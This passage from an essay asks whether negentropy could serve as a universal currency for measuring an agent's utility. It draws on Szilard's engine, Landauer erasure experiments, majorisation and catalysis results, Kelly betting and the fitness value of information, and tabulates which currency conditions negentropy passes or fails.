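An agent can use negentropy in one physical system to gain negentropy in almost any other, whereas knowing the password to one lock doesn't help it open another. In one sentence near the end of his 2021 essay on code lengths, Wentworth suggested that negentropy could be a universal resource and replace the dollars that coherence theorems usually use as a measuring stick. He offered this as a guess about where the work might lead and gave no argument for it.

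In the same passage he proposed combining his code with a generalised heat engine. The essay *generalized heat engine* describes a counterpart of a heat engine made of biased coins. Its main idea is that we can move uncertainty around without reducing it. Suppose each coin in a long row has a 90 per cent chance of showing heads, which gives it an entropy of 0.47 bits and a negentropy of 0.53 bits. We can rearrange the row's possible states, without losing any information, so that about 53 coins in every 100 almost certainly show heads and the other 47 behave like fair coins. We could then swap the 53 predictable coins for 53 random ones from another row.

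### A cost for every goal

Yudkowsky's example of a switch that decides whether the world survives shows why agents with very different goals would need negentropy. Forcing the switch into one position moves entropy elsewhere because, under the basic laws of physics, two different starting states never lead to exactly the same result. So if the switch ends up in the same position whether it started up or down, something else must end up different. For example, a photon might fly off only if the switch started down, which would turn uncertainty about the switch into uncertainty about the photon.

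This works only if the entropy of the photon's part of the world was below its maximum. The agent has used up one bit of negentropy there to gain one bit in the switch. The same is true whatever the switch controls. Building a house or tidying a room also means narrowing many possible starting arrangements to a few final ones, and each bit of narrowing uses at least one bit of negentropy from somewhere else.

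Yudkowsky added in *Measuring Optimization Power* that if our preferences didn't separate the things we care about from everything else, the second law of thermodynamics would prevent us from optimising anything. Someone who wanted the photon's state to be as definite as the switch's would gain nothing by moving the uncertainty from one to the other.

### Turning a bit into work

In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard imagined an engine that runs on information. A box at temperature $T$ contains a single molecule. We slide a partition into the middle of the box, find out which half the molecule is in, and attach a weight so that the partition lifts it when it moves towards the empty half. The molecule keeps hitting the partition and pushes it to the end of the box. A single molecule in a volume $V$ exerts an average pressure of $kT/V$, where $k$ is again Boltzmann's constant, so the work it does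 is

$$W = \int_{V_0/2}^{V_0} \frac{kT}{V}\,dV = kT\ln 2,$$

where $V_0$ is the volume of the whole box. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules. The energy comes from the heat of the surroundings, as *Information Thermodynamics* (2011) explains. The bit of information is what lets us turn that heat into work.

Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010) reported the first experiment of this type in *Information heat engine*. They pinned a particle made of polystyrene beads, each 287 nanometres across, to a glass surface in a liquid. The random motion of the liquid's molecules made the particle rotate. An electric field acted like a spiral staircase, so the particle tended to turn downhill. Every 44 milliseconds, a computer checked the particle's angle. If the particle had climbed by chance into a chosen region, the computer shifted the field so that it would settle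 on the next step up instead of falling back.

The particle was in the chosen region in 5.9 per cent of the checks, so each check supplied an average of 0.32 bits of information. The particle gained $0.062\,kT$ more free energy per cycle than the shifts in the field supplied as work, which was 28 per cent of the theoretical maximum. The result also depended on the delay between measuring and shifting. A delay of 1.1 milliseconds gave the best figures, and with long delays the particle went downhill again.

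### Paying to forget

Szilard's engine turns heat into work, but it also leaves the agent with a record of where the molecule was, which the agent has to erase before the engine can run again. This is the switch problem in another form, because two possible records have to become one. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit releases at least $kT\ln2$ of heat, which is exactly the work gained from the engine, so the engine doesn't break the second law. Looking at Yudkowsky's switch before deciding whether to flip it doesn't avoid this heat either, because it only moves the uncertainty into the agent's memory.

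Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, tested this with a one-bit memory. They switched a laser rapidly between two points to create two neighbouring wells, one of which held a silica bead 2 micrometres across. The left well stood for 0 and the right for 1. To reset the memory to 1, they lowered the barrier between the wells from more than $8kT$ to $2.2kT$, pushed the bead to the right by moving the liquid around it, and raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat released from the bead's path, typically averaging over more than 600 cycles. As they made the cycles longer, the average heat fell and levelled off at about $kT\ln 2$ ($0.693\,kT$).

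*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015), a longer account, reports that the excess heat was roughly inversely proportional to the time spent pushing. In the paper's fit, a reset releases about $1.5\,kT$ for a ten-second push and $0.72\,kT$ for an infinitely slow one. The limit of $kT\ln2$ applies only to the average. Some single resets released less heat than that, and a few absorbed heat, because the bead's random motion happened to help.

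The bead did not always end in the right well, and the main figures count only the resets in which it did. With a gentle 40-second push, about 80 per cent of resets succeeded. At that success rate, a reset removes only 0.28 bits, so the minimum is $0.19\,kT$. The average over all the resets, including the failures, was $0.26\,kT$. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) therefore describes the earlier experiment as a first test under partial erasure. Bérut and colleagues report that two independent experiments later confirmed their results.

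In principle, then, a bit can be converted into $kT\ln2$ of work, and the same amount of work can be converted back into a bit. In practice, using a bit yields less work than it takes to produce one. Toyabe's particle gained about $0.2\,kT$ per bit, while a ten-second reset of Bérut's memory took about $1.5\,kT$. Ordinary silicon circuits were much further from the limit. In 2012, according to Bérut and colleagues, they released about 1,000 times the minimum heat for each logical operation.

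### Energetic cash

Machines and animals use up free energy, the part of a system's energy that can be turned into work in surroundings at a given temperature. People usually say that they use up energy, but energy is never destroyed. *The power of being explicit* (2018) stresses the difference between the two. A battery that has run down has passed its energy on as heat, and an agent whose surroundings are all at one temperature can't get work back out of that heat.

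Free energy is closely related to negentropy. Suppose a system's state $x$ has energy $E(x)$. If we leave the system in surroundings at temperature $T$, it settles into the equilibrium distribution

$$p_{\text{eq}}(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)/kT}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For any other distribution $p$, the free energy is the average energy minus the temperature times the entropy in physical units:

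$$F(p) = \sum_x p(x)E(x) + kT\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x).$$

At equilibrium this is $-kT\ln Z$. Subtracting the equilibrium value gives

$$F(p)-F(p_{\text{eq}}) = kT\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{eq}}(x)} = (kT\ln 2)\,D(p\,\|\,p_{\text{eq}}),$$

with $D$ in bits. Esposito and Van den Broeck (2011), in *Second law and Landauer principle far from equilibrium*, proved that this is the most work anyone can extract as the system returns to equilibrium, if its energy levels are the same at the end as at the start. If nobody extracts any work, the total entropy of the system and its surroundings rises by exactly $D$. So $D$ is the negentropy of the two together, and each bit of it is worth $kT\ln2$ of work.

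The KL divergence from equilibrium needs a baseline, as bits of optimisation do. But the energy levels and the temperature determine this baseline, so nobody has to imagine a world without the optimiser.

In an example from Esposito and Van den Broeck, a wall confines a gas of $N$ molecules to the left half of a box. Each molecule could be in either half at equilibrium, so the gas holds $N$ bits of negentropy. If the gas pushes the wall slowly to the right, it does $N\,kT\ln2$ of work. For a litre of air at room temperature, which contains about $2.4\times10^{22}$ molecules, this is 70 joules. If somebody removes the wall instead, the gas spreads through the box, does no work and loses all $N$ bits. Coherence arguments need a way for an agent to waste a resource, and removing the wall is a clear physical example.

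Free energy can also pass from one system to another. *The power of being explicit* notes that the total cannot increase, but one system can gain free energy if another loses at least as much. For example, food can power a muscle, which can lift a weight. The free energies of independent systems in the same surroundings add, because the KL divergence of the pair is the sum of their separate divergences. An agent can usually waste any free energy it doesn't need. Negentropy therefore appears to have both properties that Wentworth named for money. *Maximizing free energy gain* (2017) makes the same comparison, calling the work we can extract from a system its energetic "cash on hand".

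### Ten rocks on a wall

Wentworth had already discussed energy as a kind of money with the critic who doubted that bits measure difficulty. The critic described a wall with ten rows of ten pigeonholes, and ten heavy rocks. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row, another wants them in the left column, and a third wants them in the top row. If the rocks are identical, there are about 17 trillion ways to place them, so each person wants the same 44 bits of narrowing. But the top row takes much more work. To put numbers on the example, suppose that each rock weighs 10 kilograms and the rows are 20 centimetres apart:

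| Arrangement | Narrowing | Extra work compared with the bottom row | The same work in bits at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom row | 44 bits | 0 J | 0 |
| Left column | 44 bits | about 880 J | $3\times10^{23}$ |
| Top row | 44 bits | about 1,770 J | $6\times10^{23}$ |

Wentworth answered that we were looking at only one part of the world. Energy matters because it is limited and has many other uses, so keeping it in the top row means giving up those uses. We could recover the work by letting the rocks drive a machine on their way down, but then they would no longer be in the top row. In his words, energy "couples" the wall to the rest of the world. If we include the other systems that could have used the energy, their descriptions become longer when the rocks go to the top, so this tradeoff does show up in bits. He added that coherence theorems assume this kind of limited, exchangeable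 resource. He gave this answer more than a year before he posed the measuring-stick question.

The critic still objected that the amount of narrowing has little to do with either the resources used or expected utility. A charged battery has few possible states, but there are many once its energy has become waste heat. Running down a battery to turn a huge stone die to a chosen face therefore leaves the world with more possible states than leaving the battery alone. The same energy could instead arrange 1,000 small dice. A cube has 24 orientations, so turning one die to a chosen orientation narrows the possibilities by 4.6 bits, while setting 1,000 dice narrows them by about 4,600 bits, although both use up the same battery.

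This objection is right about narrowing, but it doesn't count against negentropy as a currency. A currency has to measure what the agent gives up, not how many bits it gets, and running down the battery uses the same amount of negentropy in both cases.

### Entropy from an ordering

Physicists can construct entropy from a ranking of states, much as decision theorists construct utility from a ranking of options. Lieb and Yngvason (1999), in *The Physics and Mathematics of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, begin by asking which states of a system we can turn into which others by an adiabatic process. They call a process adiabatic, however violent it is, if it has no lasting effect outside the system except possibly to raise or lower a weight. For example, a falling weight can drive a paddle that stirs cold water until it is warm, but no adiabatic process turns the warm water back into cold.

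Their axioms resemble those for rods and for preferences. If we can turn $X$ into $Y$ and $Y$ into $Z$, we can turn $X$ into $Z$. If a process is possible for one kilogram, it is possible for two. Combining two systems doesn't prevent any change that was possible for each separately. They also require that, for any two states of the same chemical composition, we can turn at least one into the other. From these and a few further axioms they prove that there is a function $S$, the entropy, such that we can turn $X$ into $Y$ adiabatically exactly when

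$$S(X)\le S(Y).$$

The construction works like the traveller's lottery. We assign an entropy of 0 to a kilogram of water at 20 °C and 1 to a kilogram at 80 °C. To find the entropy of a kilogram in some state between them, we divide a kilogram into a share $\lambda$ at 80 °C and the rest at 20 °C, and find the largest $\lambda$ from which we can still reach that state. With half at each temperature, an ideal engine running between the two halves can bring both to 48.6 °C and lift a weight with about 5.8 kilojoules of work. The engine can also run backwards and restore the original halves, so water at 48.6 °C has an entropy of 1/2 on this scale. Pouring the halves together gives water at 50 °C and does no work.

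| | Expected utility | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The ordering | Which lottery the agent prefers | Which state we can turn into which |
| What we mix to set the scale | Chances of two outcomes | Amounts of material in two states |
| Completeness | Any two lotteries | Any two states of the same composition |
| What we are free to choose | Unit and zero | Unit and zero |

In 2001 Juan Candeal and colleagues pointed out this similarity between the economist's search for a utility function and the physicist's search for an entropy function. The theorems share a form because they make similar assumptions about an ordering, but the two orderings are different. A similar theorem holds for the lengths of rods, and that doesn't make length a measure of utility. Someone who prefers a bath at 48.6 °C to one at 20 °C or 80 °C ranks the middle state first, while entropy places it between the other two.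 Her preferences can also differ from her neighbour's, but which states of water can be turned into which others is the same for both of them.

The parallel is weakest for completeness. Lieb and Yngvason derive the comparability of states from assumptions about pressure and thermal equilibrium, whereas almost all earlier authors took it for granted. *Bluff your way in the second law of thermodynamics* remarks that anyone who already finds comparability plausible can get the entropy principle without the derivation's additional axiom. There seems to be no similar derivation for preferences, showing that a person must be able to rank a Fabergé egg against a wedding album.

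Entropy also has a common unit across systems, so a bit of negentropy is the same amount in any two tanks, whoever owns them. Ann's and Ben's utilities have no common unit. Lieb and Yngvason show that we can choose the units for all systems together so that the entropy of two systems is the sum of their separate entropies. That sum then determines exactly which joint changes are possible, including those in which one system's entropy falls because the other's rises. If we multiplied one tank's entropy by 1,000, we would wrongly predict which exchanges with a second tank could happen. We can rescale Ben's utility in the same way without making a wrong prediction, because no ordering of joint outcomes follows from his preferences and Ann's alone.

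The theorem covers only equilibrium states, and its derivation doesn't use probabilities. Lieb and Yngvason note in *The Mathematical Structure of the Second Law of Thermodynamics* that it doesn't need the formula that defines entropy as an average over probabilities. We therefore can't use the theorem to work out what one bit in a memory is worth, and we still need the arguments of Szilard and Landauer for that.

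### Waiting for a colder universe

Landauer's minimum is proportional to temperature, so the same energy can erase more bits in colder surroundings. In 2017 Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković used this to suggest why we see no aliens. The radiation that fills space is now about 2.7 kelvin and will get far colder as the universe expands. A civilisation that saved its energy until then could erase about $10^{30}$ times as many bits as it could now, so advanced civilisations might be dormant until then.

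Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that this assumes a computer can get rid of its entropy only by releasing it into the background radiation. The universe today also contains huge systems that are far from their maximum entropy. A civilisation could move entropy into these systems, using one bit of negentropy for each bit erased, and this rate doesn't improve with time.

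The gas in half a box shows the difference. Its $N$ bits of negentropy provide $N\,kT\ln2$ of work, and each erasure requires $kT\ln2$, so it pays for $N$ erasures at any temperature. A battery with energy $E$ pays for

$$\frac{E}{kT\ln 2}$$

erasures, which is 100 times as many at 3 kelvin as at 300. A civilisation with nothing but charged batteries and a cold sky would therefore gain by waiting, and Bennett and his colleagues allowed that the original assumption may hold in the distant future. One surrounded by unused negentropy has no such reason to wait. The two groups disagree about which resource is scarce. As the universe cools, the price of an erasure falls if we count it in joules but stays at one bit if we count it in negentropy.

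## Which conditions does negentropy fail, and when does it work?

Erasing a bit uses one bit of negentropy at any temperature, but a constant rate isn't enough to make a resource a measure of utility. The agent must also prefer more of the resource to less, be able to exchange it for whatever the observer wants to measure, and give it up in amounts that can be added together. Negentropy meets most of these conditions only under particular assumptions.

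### Coins that hold more together than apart

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and then sets a second coin to match. Each coin alone is equally likely to show heads or tails, so each has a negentropy of 0. But the pair can only be in two of its four possible states, so together the coins have a negentropy of 1 bit. In general,

$$J(X,Y) = J(X) + J(Y) + I(X;Y),$$

where $I(X;Y)$ is again the mutual information between the two. Amounts of negentropy therefore add only when the systems are independent.

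An agent can use the extra bit. If it turns the second coin over whenever the first shows tails, the second coin will always show heads, while the first stays as random as before. *The resource theory of informational nonequilibrium in thermodynamics* (Gour, Müller and colleagues, 2013) treats the matched pair as equivalent to a single coin in a known state, because an agent that can act on both coins can move the order from the pair into one of them without using up any negentropy.

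A problem arises when the coins have different owners. If Ann has the pair and gives one coin to Ben, she loses 1 bit of negentropy and he gains none. They can recover the bit only by cooperating. The order can also be harder to find. If a machine sets three coins so that the number of heads is always even, any two of them behave like independent fair coins, but the three together have 1 bit of negentropy. An observer who checked them only in pairs would conclude that they had none.

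Mutual information is never negative, so adding the separate amounts of negentropy can understate the total but not overstate it. The error is negligible for two charged batteries in different rooms.

### When a bit won't buy 0.64 bits

Suppose a marble is in one of four slots, with probabilities $p = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0)$ or $q = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$.

| | $p$ | $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the likeliest slot | 0.5 | 0.7 |
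| Of the two likeliest | 1 | 0.8 |
| Of the three likeliest | 1 | 0.9 |
| Negentropy in bits | 1 | 0.64 |

An agent can rearrange the states of a system reversibly, bring in other systems that are completely random, and discard systems. None of these operations adds order. The agent can't use them to turn $p$ into $q$, even though $p$ has more negentropy. The most it can do is average over rearrangements. For example, it can toss a coin, rearrange the slots one way for heads and another for tails, and then forget how the coin landed. Every rearrangement of $p$ gives each slot a probability of at most 0.5, so no average of them can give one slot 0.7, as $q$ does.

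The exact condition is called majorisation. One distribution majorises another if its largest probability is at least as large as the other's, its two largest have at least as large a sum, and so on down the list. Horodecki, Horodecki and Oppenheim prove in *Reversible transformations from pure to mixed states* that, for systems with the same number of states, an agent can turn the first distribution into the second, to any accuracy, exactly when the first majorises the second. In the table, $p$ has the smaller value in the first row and $q$ in the second, so neither can become the other. Majorisation therefore leaves some pairs unranked, much as a person may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album.

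The gaps show up in prices. As a standard currency, Gour and colleagues use systems that are equally likely to be in any of a limited share of their states, like a marble confined to 4 of 16 slots, which is worth 2 bits. For a system with $n$ states, they find that

$$\text{cost} = \log_2(n\,p_{\max}), \qquad \text{yield} = \log_2\frac{n}{\text{number of states with nonzero probability}}.$$

The cost of a distribution is the least currency needed to make it, and the yield is the most currency the agent can get back from it. For $p$, both are 1 bit. For $q$, the cost is $\log_2 2.8 = 1.49$ bits and the yield is 0, because every slot has some chance of holding the marble. An agent that starts with $p$ has to add 0.49 bits to make $q$. To get back to $p$, it needs a full bit, because $q$ yields nothing.

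This seems to contradict the result of Esposito and Van den Broeck, which puts the work in $q$ at 0.64 bits' worth, each worth $kT\ln2$. But their figure is an average, whereas the yield is what the agent can get for certain. To reach the average, an agent could suddenly change the energies of the slots so that $q$ becomes the equilibrium distribution, and then slowly make them equal again. If the marble is in the likeliest slot, the agent gains 1.49 bits' worth of work. Otherwise it loses 1.32 bits' worth. The average is

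$$0.7 \times 1.49 - 0.3 \times 1.32 = 0.64.$$

So $q$ depends on the agent's attitude to risk, which is one of the things the observer wanted to find out.

### Why large systems need only one number

With many independent marbles, the gains and losses average out. Suppose $n$ marbles each follow $q$, whose entropy is 1.36 bits. For large $n$, almost all the probability is spread roughly evenly over about $2^{1.36n}$ of the $4^n$ arrangements. The row is then close to a standard currency system worth $0.64n$ bits, and the difference per marble between the bits needed to make the row and the bits it yields shrinks towards zero. Horodecki and colleagues show that the best exchange rate between large numbers of copies is the ratio of their negentropies, and that the exchange is reversible. A million copies of $p$ will make about 1.55 million copies of $q$, which will make about a million copies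 of $p$ again.

The agent must accept a small chance of failure, which falls as the number of copies grows. If it insists on certainty, even a million copies of $q$ yield nothing, because every arrangement of the marbles has some chance of occurring.

Equipment can make some otherwise impossible changes to a single system possible. Suppose an agent wants to turn the distribution (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0) into (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1). Majorisation rules this out, because the two largest probabilities add up to 0.75 in the first distribution and 0.8 in the second. But if the agent borrows a biased coin that shows one side 60 per cent of the time, the first distribution together with the coin majorises the second together with the coin. The agent can then make the change and return the coin with the same bias, which is why physicists call such a coin a catalyst.

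Brandão, Horodecki and colleagues (2013), in *The second laws of quantum thermodynamics*, worked out what remains impossible when any catalyst is available. When all states have the same energy, a whole family of quantities must not increase:

$$J_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log_2 \sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\,n^{\alpha-1}, \qquad \alpha \ge 0.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes ordinary negentropy. As $\alpha$ approaches 0 it becomes the yield, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit it becomes the cost. If the energies differ, each member of the family corresponds to a kind of free energy, so there are infinitely many second laws. Even a catalyst that comes back unchanged can't help turn $p$ into $q$ or $q$ into $p$, because the first would raise the cost from 1 to 1.49 and the second would raise the yield from 0 to 1. In large systems without strong correlations, all the members have nearly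 the same value, which is why one second law is usually enough. With long-range interactions, they can differ even in a large system.

These laws depend on how closely the returned catalyst must match the original. Brandão and colleagues show that if we tolerate any fixed error, however small, a large enough catalyst allows every transformation. The agent takes a little order from each part of the catalyst, and the whole barely changes. *Catalysis in Quantum Information Theory* (2023) calls this embezzlement and notes that it breaks even the ordinary second law.

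A different relaxation makes a single number sufficient again. Wilming (2020), in *Entropy and reversible catalysis*, requires the catalyst to return to its exact original state but lets it become correlated with the system. An agent can then turn one distribution into another, to any accuracy, if and only if entropy doesn't fall. *Correlated catalyst in quantum thermodynamics* (2024) proves a similar theorem for quantum systems at a fixed temperature, with free energy in place of entropy. Under Wilming's rule, an agent can turn $p$ into $q$, because the entropy rises from 1 bit to 1.36. The 0.36 bits of negentropy that the marble loses are in its correlation with the catalyst. Like Ann and Ben's coins, the marble and catalyst have more negentropy together than the sum of what each has separately, so one number is enough only if we don't count the correlation as part of the marble's negentropy.

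### What a currency must do

Krämer and del Rio (2016), in *Currencies in resource theories*, ask what a set of resources needs to serve as a currency for others. They start with two requirements. First, an agent must be able to turn at least one of any two amounts of the currency into the other. Second, the agent must be able to make every resource of interest from enough currency, and to convert every such resource into some amount of currency, possibly zero. These requirements are enough to define a cost and a yield for each resource, and the cost is never lower than the yield. If the yield of one resource exceeds the cost of another, the agent can always turn the first into the second by converting the first into currency and using that currency to make the second.

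They then add two conditions, independence and fairness. Independence lets the agent spend currency without disturbing the resource it is buying. Fairness means that the price of a conversion doesn't depend on how much currency the agent holds. It is the physical counterpart of the test for quasilinear utility, in which we gave the diner a large sum and asked her price again.

The entropy-based currency isn't fair in small systems. If the only currency is a single two-state system, it is worth either 0 or 1 bit. Making a coin that shows heads 51 per cent of the time then takes a whole bit, although the coin's negentropy is only about 0.0003 bits. With a large enough stock of currency, the amount needed falls to about 0.03 bits. The lack of smaller amounts is rarely a problem outside the laboratory, because one bit is worth so little work.

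Even a fair currency of this kind describes only what an agent can make. Its order comes from which conversions are possible, but an observer of the agent's choices would need an order based on the agent's preferences.

### Who can tell two gases apart?

How much negentropy a coin provides depends on what the agent knows about it. A coin lying on a table is worth 1 bit to an agent who knows that it shows heads. The same coin yields nothing to an agent who knows only that it shows either heads or tails, because no single procedure turns both cases into heads without using up order somewhere else. Krämer and del Rio make the same point about a quantum bit.

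The physicist Edwin Jaynes showed that this also applies to ordinary gases. In *The Gibbs Paradox* (1992), he imagined two kinds of argon that present-day chemists can't tell apart. A partition separates half a litre of one kind from half a litre of the other, at the same temperature and pressure. For these chemists, removing the partition changes nothing, and putting it back restores the original state. He then imagined the discovery of "whifnium", a substance that dissolves only one of the two kinds. With walls that each let through only one kind of argon, an agent could make each gas push a wall as it spread into the other half. At room temperature, the two gases would do about 70 joules of work in total, as much as the litre of air in the earlier example.

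So the separated gases have about $2.4\times10^{22}$ bits of negentropy for whoever has the walls, and none for anybody else. Jaynes concluded that entropy depends on which variables an experimenter can measure and control. Someone who secretly controls an extra variable can appear to the others to break the second law.

Entropy is still objective here, since anyone can check whether the walls lift a weight, but there is a problem with using it to measure utility. If Ben, who has no such walls, removes the partition to make room on a shelf, an observer who knows about whifnium might conclude that he values the space at more than 70 joules, even though he gave up nothing he could have used. Lieb and Yngvason's entropy is the same for all agents only because their theory allows everyone the same processes.

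### Poisonous mushrooms

Even if two agents have the same abilities, the same amount of negentropy can be worth much more to one than to the other. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen argued in *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971) that low entropy is necessary for a thing to have economic value, but not sufficient. His example was poisonous mushrooms, which have low entropy but no economic value.

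Poisonous mushrooms can be burned, but in practice a hungry person cannot turn them into dinner at anything near a lossless rate. If people could turn any form of negentropy into any other without loss, a kilogram of poisonous mushrooms would be worth as much as other goods with the same negentropy, because its owner could convert it into whichever of them she wanted. Particular forms of negentropy, such as a charged battery, also fail separability, for the same reason petrol does.

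Some researchers have tried to explain prices by energy. Robert Costanza reported in *Embodied Energy and Economic Valuation* (1980) that, across the sectors of the American economy, the dollar value of output closely followed the energy used directly and indirectly to produce it, once he included the energy needed to support workers and government. The correlation depends largely on that inclusion, which turns wages into a form of energy. David Huettner had already objected to valuing goods by energy in *Net Energy Analysis* (1976), and he seems right that prices also reflect other scarce inputs, such as labour and capital. Besides, we could learn from a correlation between energy and price what goods cost to produce, but not how much a particular buyer wants them.

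### A resource that nobody runs short of

An agent's choices reveal the value of a resource only if the resource limits what it can do. Suppose an agent chooses $x$ to maximise $u(x)$, and this uses $c(x)$ bits out of a supply of $N$. Let $\lambda$ be the utility that one more bit would bring. Under the usual conditions for such problems, the best choice satisfies

$$\lambda\,\bigl[N - c(x)\bigr] = 0.$$

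If the agent has bits left over, $\lambda$ must be zero, so the agent doesn't care about having a few more or fewer. Bits then fail the first condition for a measuring stick.

Computers are in this position relative to Landauer's limit. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor released in 2022, performs just under $10^{15}$ sixteen-bit operations a second using 700 watts. That is about $7\times10^{-13}$ joules per operation, about 250 million times the minimum for erasing one bit at room temperature. Each operation erases many bits, but even if it erased 10,000, the processor would still use about 25,000 times the minimum. Newer processors are several times more efficient, which hardly narrows the gap.

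An engineer choosing between two programs that take the same time and electricity has no reason to care if one erases twice as many bits, so the number of bits erased can't reveal her trade-offs. Free energy, as measured by the electricity meter, can reveal some of them because she does care about electricity.

Cells come much closer to the limit. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells across the range of life* (Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues, 2017) estimates that building proteins from genetic instructions uses only about ten times the Landauer minimum. The number of bits processed may therefore be a better guide to the trade-offs of a starving bacterium, like the *E. coli* in Wentworth's question, than to those of a company with a data centre.

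### A tip worth exactly its bits

There are agents for whom bits measure utility exactly. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, considered a gambler who gets tips through an unreliable channel. Suppose she can bet on either side of an even contest, winning a dollar for each dollar staked, and her tips are right 75 per cent of the time. If she stakes a share $f$ of her money on each tip, her money grows by an average of

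$$G(f) = 0.75\log_2(1+f) + 0.25\log_2(1-f)$$

doublings per bet. This is highest when $f$ is one half, where it equals 0.19. Without tips the best she can do is zero.

The same number measures the information in a tip. Before the tip, the two results are equally likely, so their entropy is 1 bit. Afterwards their probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, so the entropy is 0.81 bits and the distribution has gained 0.19 bits of negentropy. After 100 bets with 75 wins, the gambler has about 480,000 (roughly $2^{18.9}$) times as much money as she started with.

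If her utility is the base-2 logarithm of her wealth, each tip adds exactly 0.19 to her expected utility, however rich she is. In dollars its value varies. She would give up about 12 per cent of her wealth for one tip, which is $12 if she has $100 and about $1,200 if she has $10,000. Bits therefore have the constant marginal value that dollars lack for her. (The unit of utility is still our choice.)

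Kelly used the logarithm because each bet multiplies the gambler's money by some factor, so the logarithms of these factors add and the law of large numbers applies to them. He did not assume that gamblers have logarithmic utility. His argument is about long runs, though, and an agent can reasonably care about something else.

A gambler whose utility is her wealth stakes everything on each of the first tipster's tips. This multiplies her expected wealth by 1.5 each time, although she will almost certainly be ruined if she continues. Suppose a second tipster names the winner with certainty before 19 per cent of the contests and says nothing before the rest. These tips also carry 0.19 bits per contest on average, and the logarithmic gambler values both tipsters equally. For the gambler with linear utility, the first tipster adds 50 per cent to her expected wealth per contest and the second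 only 19 per cent, so she can't choose between them by comparing the number of bits they provide.

The value of a tip also depends on the odds. If the bookmaker pays a profit of only 80 cents on each winning dollar, the logarithmic gambler can gain at most 0.12 doublings per bet from tips that are right 75 per cent of the time. Tips that are right 55 per cent of the time still carry about 0.007 bits of information each, but they are worthless to her because every bet would lose money on average.

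Kelly's arithmetic also applies to the marble with distribution $q$. Suppose a race has four horses, each of which returns four times the stake if it wins, and a gambler bets all her money on them in the proportions 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. She ends with 2.8 times her money if the favourite wins and 0.4 times otherwise. The base-2 logarithms of these multiples are 1.49 and −1.32, the same as the engine's gain and loss. If $q$ gives the horses' true chances, she averages 0.64 doublings per race. So 0.64 bits is the right value of $q$ both for a gambler with logarithmic utility for money and for an agent that wants to maximize its average work.

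### Seeds that follow a cue

Matina Donaldson-Matasci, Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann found a biological parallel in *The fitness value of information* (2010). Populations multiply from one generation to the next, as a gambler's money does from one bet to the next. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely, and each seed of a desert plant can develop in a form suited to one or the other. A seed that matches the year leaves four offspring and one that doesn't leaves none. Without any warning, the best a lineage can do is to produce half of each form, which doubles its numbers every year. Now suppose that a cue, such as the temperature of the soil, predicts the year correctly 75 per cent of the time. If three quarters of the seeds follow the cue, the population triples in the years when the cue is right and stays the same when it is wrong:

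$$0.75\log_2 3 + 0.25\log_2 1 = 1.19 \text{ doublings a year}.$$

The cue has added 0.19 doublings, exactly the information it carries.

Donaldson-Matasci and her colleagues found this equality only in certain cases. Otherwise, in their model, the information in a cue is an upper limit on how much the cue can increase the growth rate. For example, if seeds of the wrong form left two offspring instead of none, the same cue would add only 0.17 doublings, because each mistake would lose fewer offspring.

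Even the limit holds only if the whole population faces the same weather and receives the same cue. If each seed had its own independent weather and cue, a large population could triple every year by letting every seed follow its cue. The cue would then add 0.58 doublings, three times the information it carries. Like a gambler who can spread her money over thousands of separate bets, the lineage would depend only on the average result.

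The logarithm in this example comes from how populations grow, and doesn't require the plants to have preferences. It makes bits a good measure of growth for lineages that share their risks, but this doesn't show that bits measure utility for every agent.

| Condition | Result | Reason or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can waste it | Passed | A gas can spread through a box without doing any work |
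| It comes in fine enough amounts | Passed for everyday systems | One bit is a tiny amount of work, though a single two-state system gives no change |
| Amounts add | Passed under assumptions | The systems must be independent |
| The amount determines which exchanges are possible | Passed under assumptions | There must be many independent copies and a tolerance for small errors, or a catalyst that may become correlated |
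| The agent prefers more of it | Passed under assumptions | The agent must control it, be able to use it in that form, and not have more than it needs |
| Its value doesn't depend on the thing measured | Passed under assumptions | The agent must be able to convert it freely into other forms |
| Equal amounts are worth equal utility to one agent | Passed under assumptions | Examples are logarithmic utility with fair odds, and risk neutrality about work |
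| A system holds the same amount for every agent | Failed | Agents differ in what they can distinguish and control |
| The amount determines economic value | Failed | Poisonous mushrooms have low entropy too |
| Equal amounts mean equal utility for different agents | Failed | Somebody still has to choose how to compare their scales |

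## How could a measuring stick be found in an unfamiliar world?

Negentropy passes most of these tests only for agents we already know something about. We can offer a diner a trade, or ask whether a gambler's utility is logarithmic. Wentworth's program would have no agents to question and couldn't assume that the world contains energy. It could use only the states of the world's parts and how they change.

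### Clues that a flame also provides

One reader of Wentworth's question suggested watching how fast a system produces entropy. If the rate keeps rising, the reader argued, some optimiser must be pushing the system through an ever narrower band of states. A resource might then be the entropy an agent is willing to produce to get from one state to another. But the rate can also rise without an optimiser, as it does when a flame spreads through dry grass or as the Sun slowly brightens. The test also misses agents who deliberately reduce entropy production, such as an engineer who insulates her house.

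Another reader proposed looking for structures that turn small actions into large, distant effects. Pressing a key can send a bushel of apples across the planet, because people have built wires, ships and warehouses. On this view, resources are the structures that carry and amplify an agent's outputs. The reader said they had no idea how to turn this into a method for a universe with strange physics.

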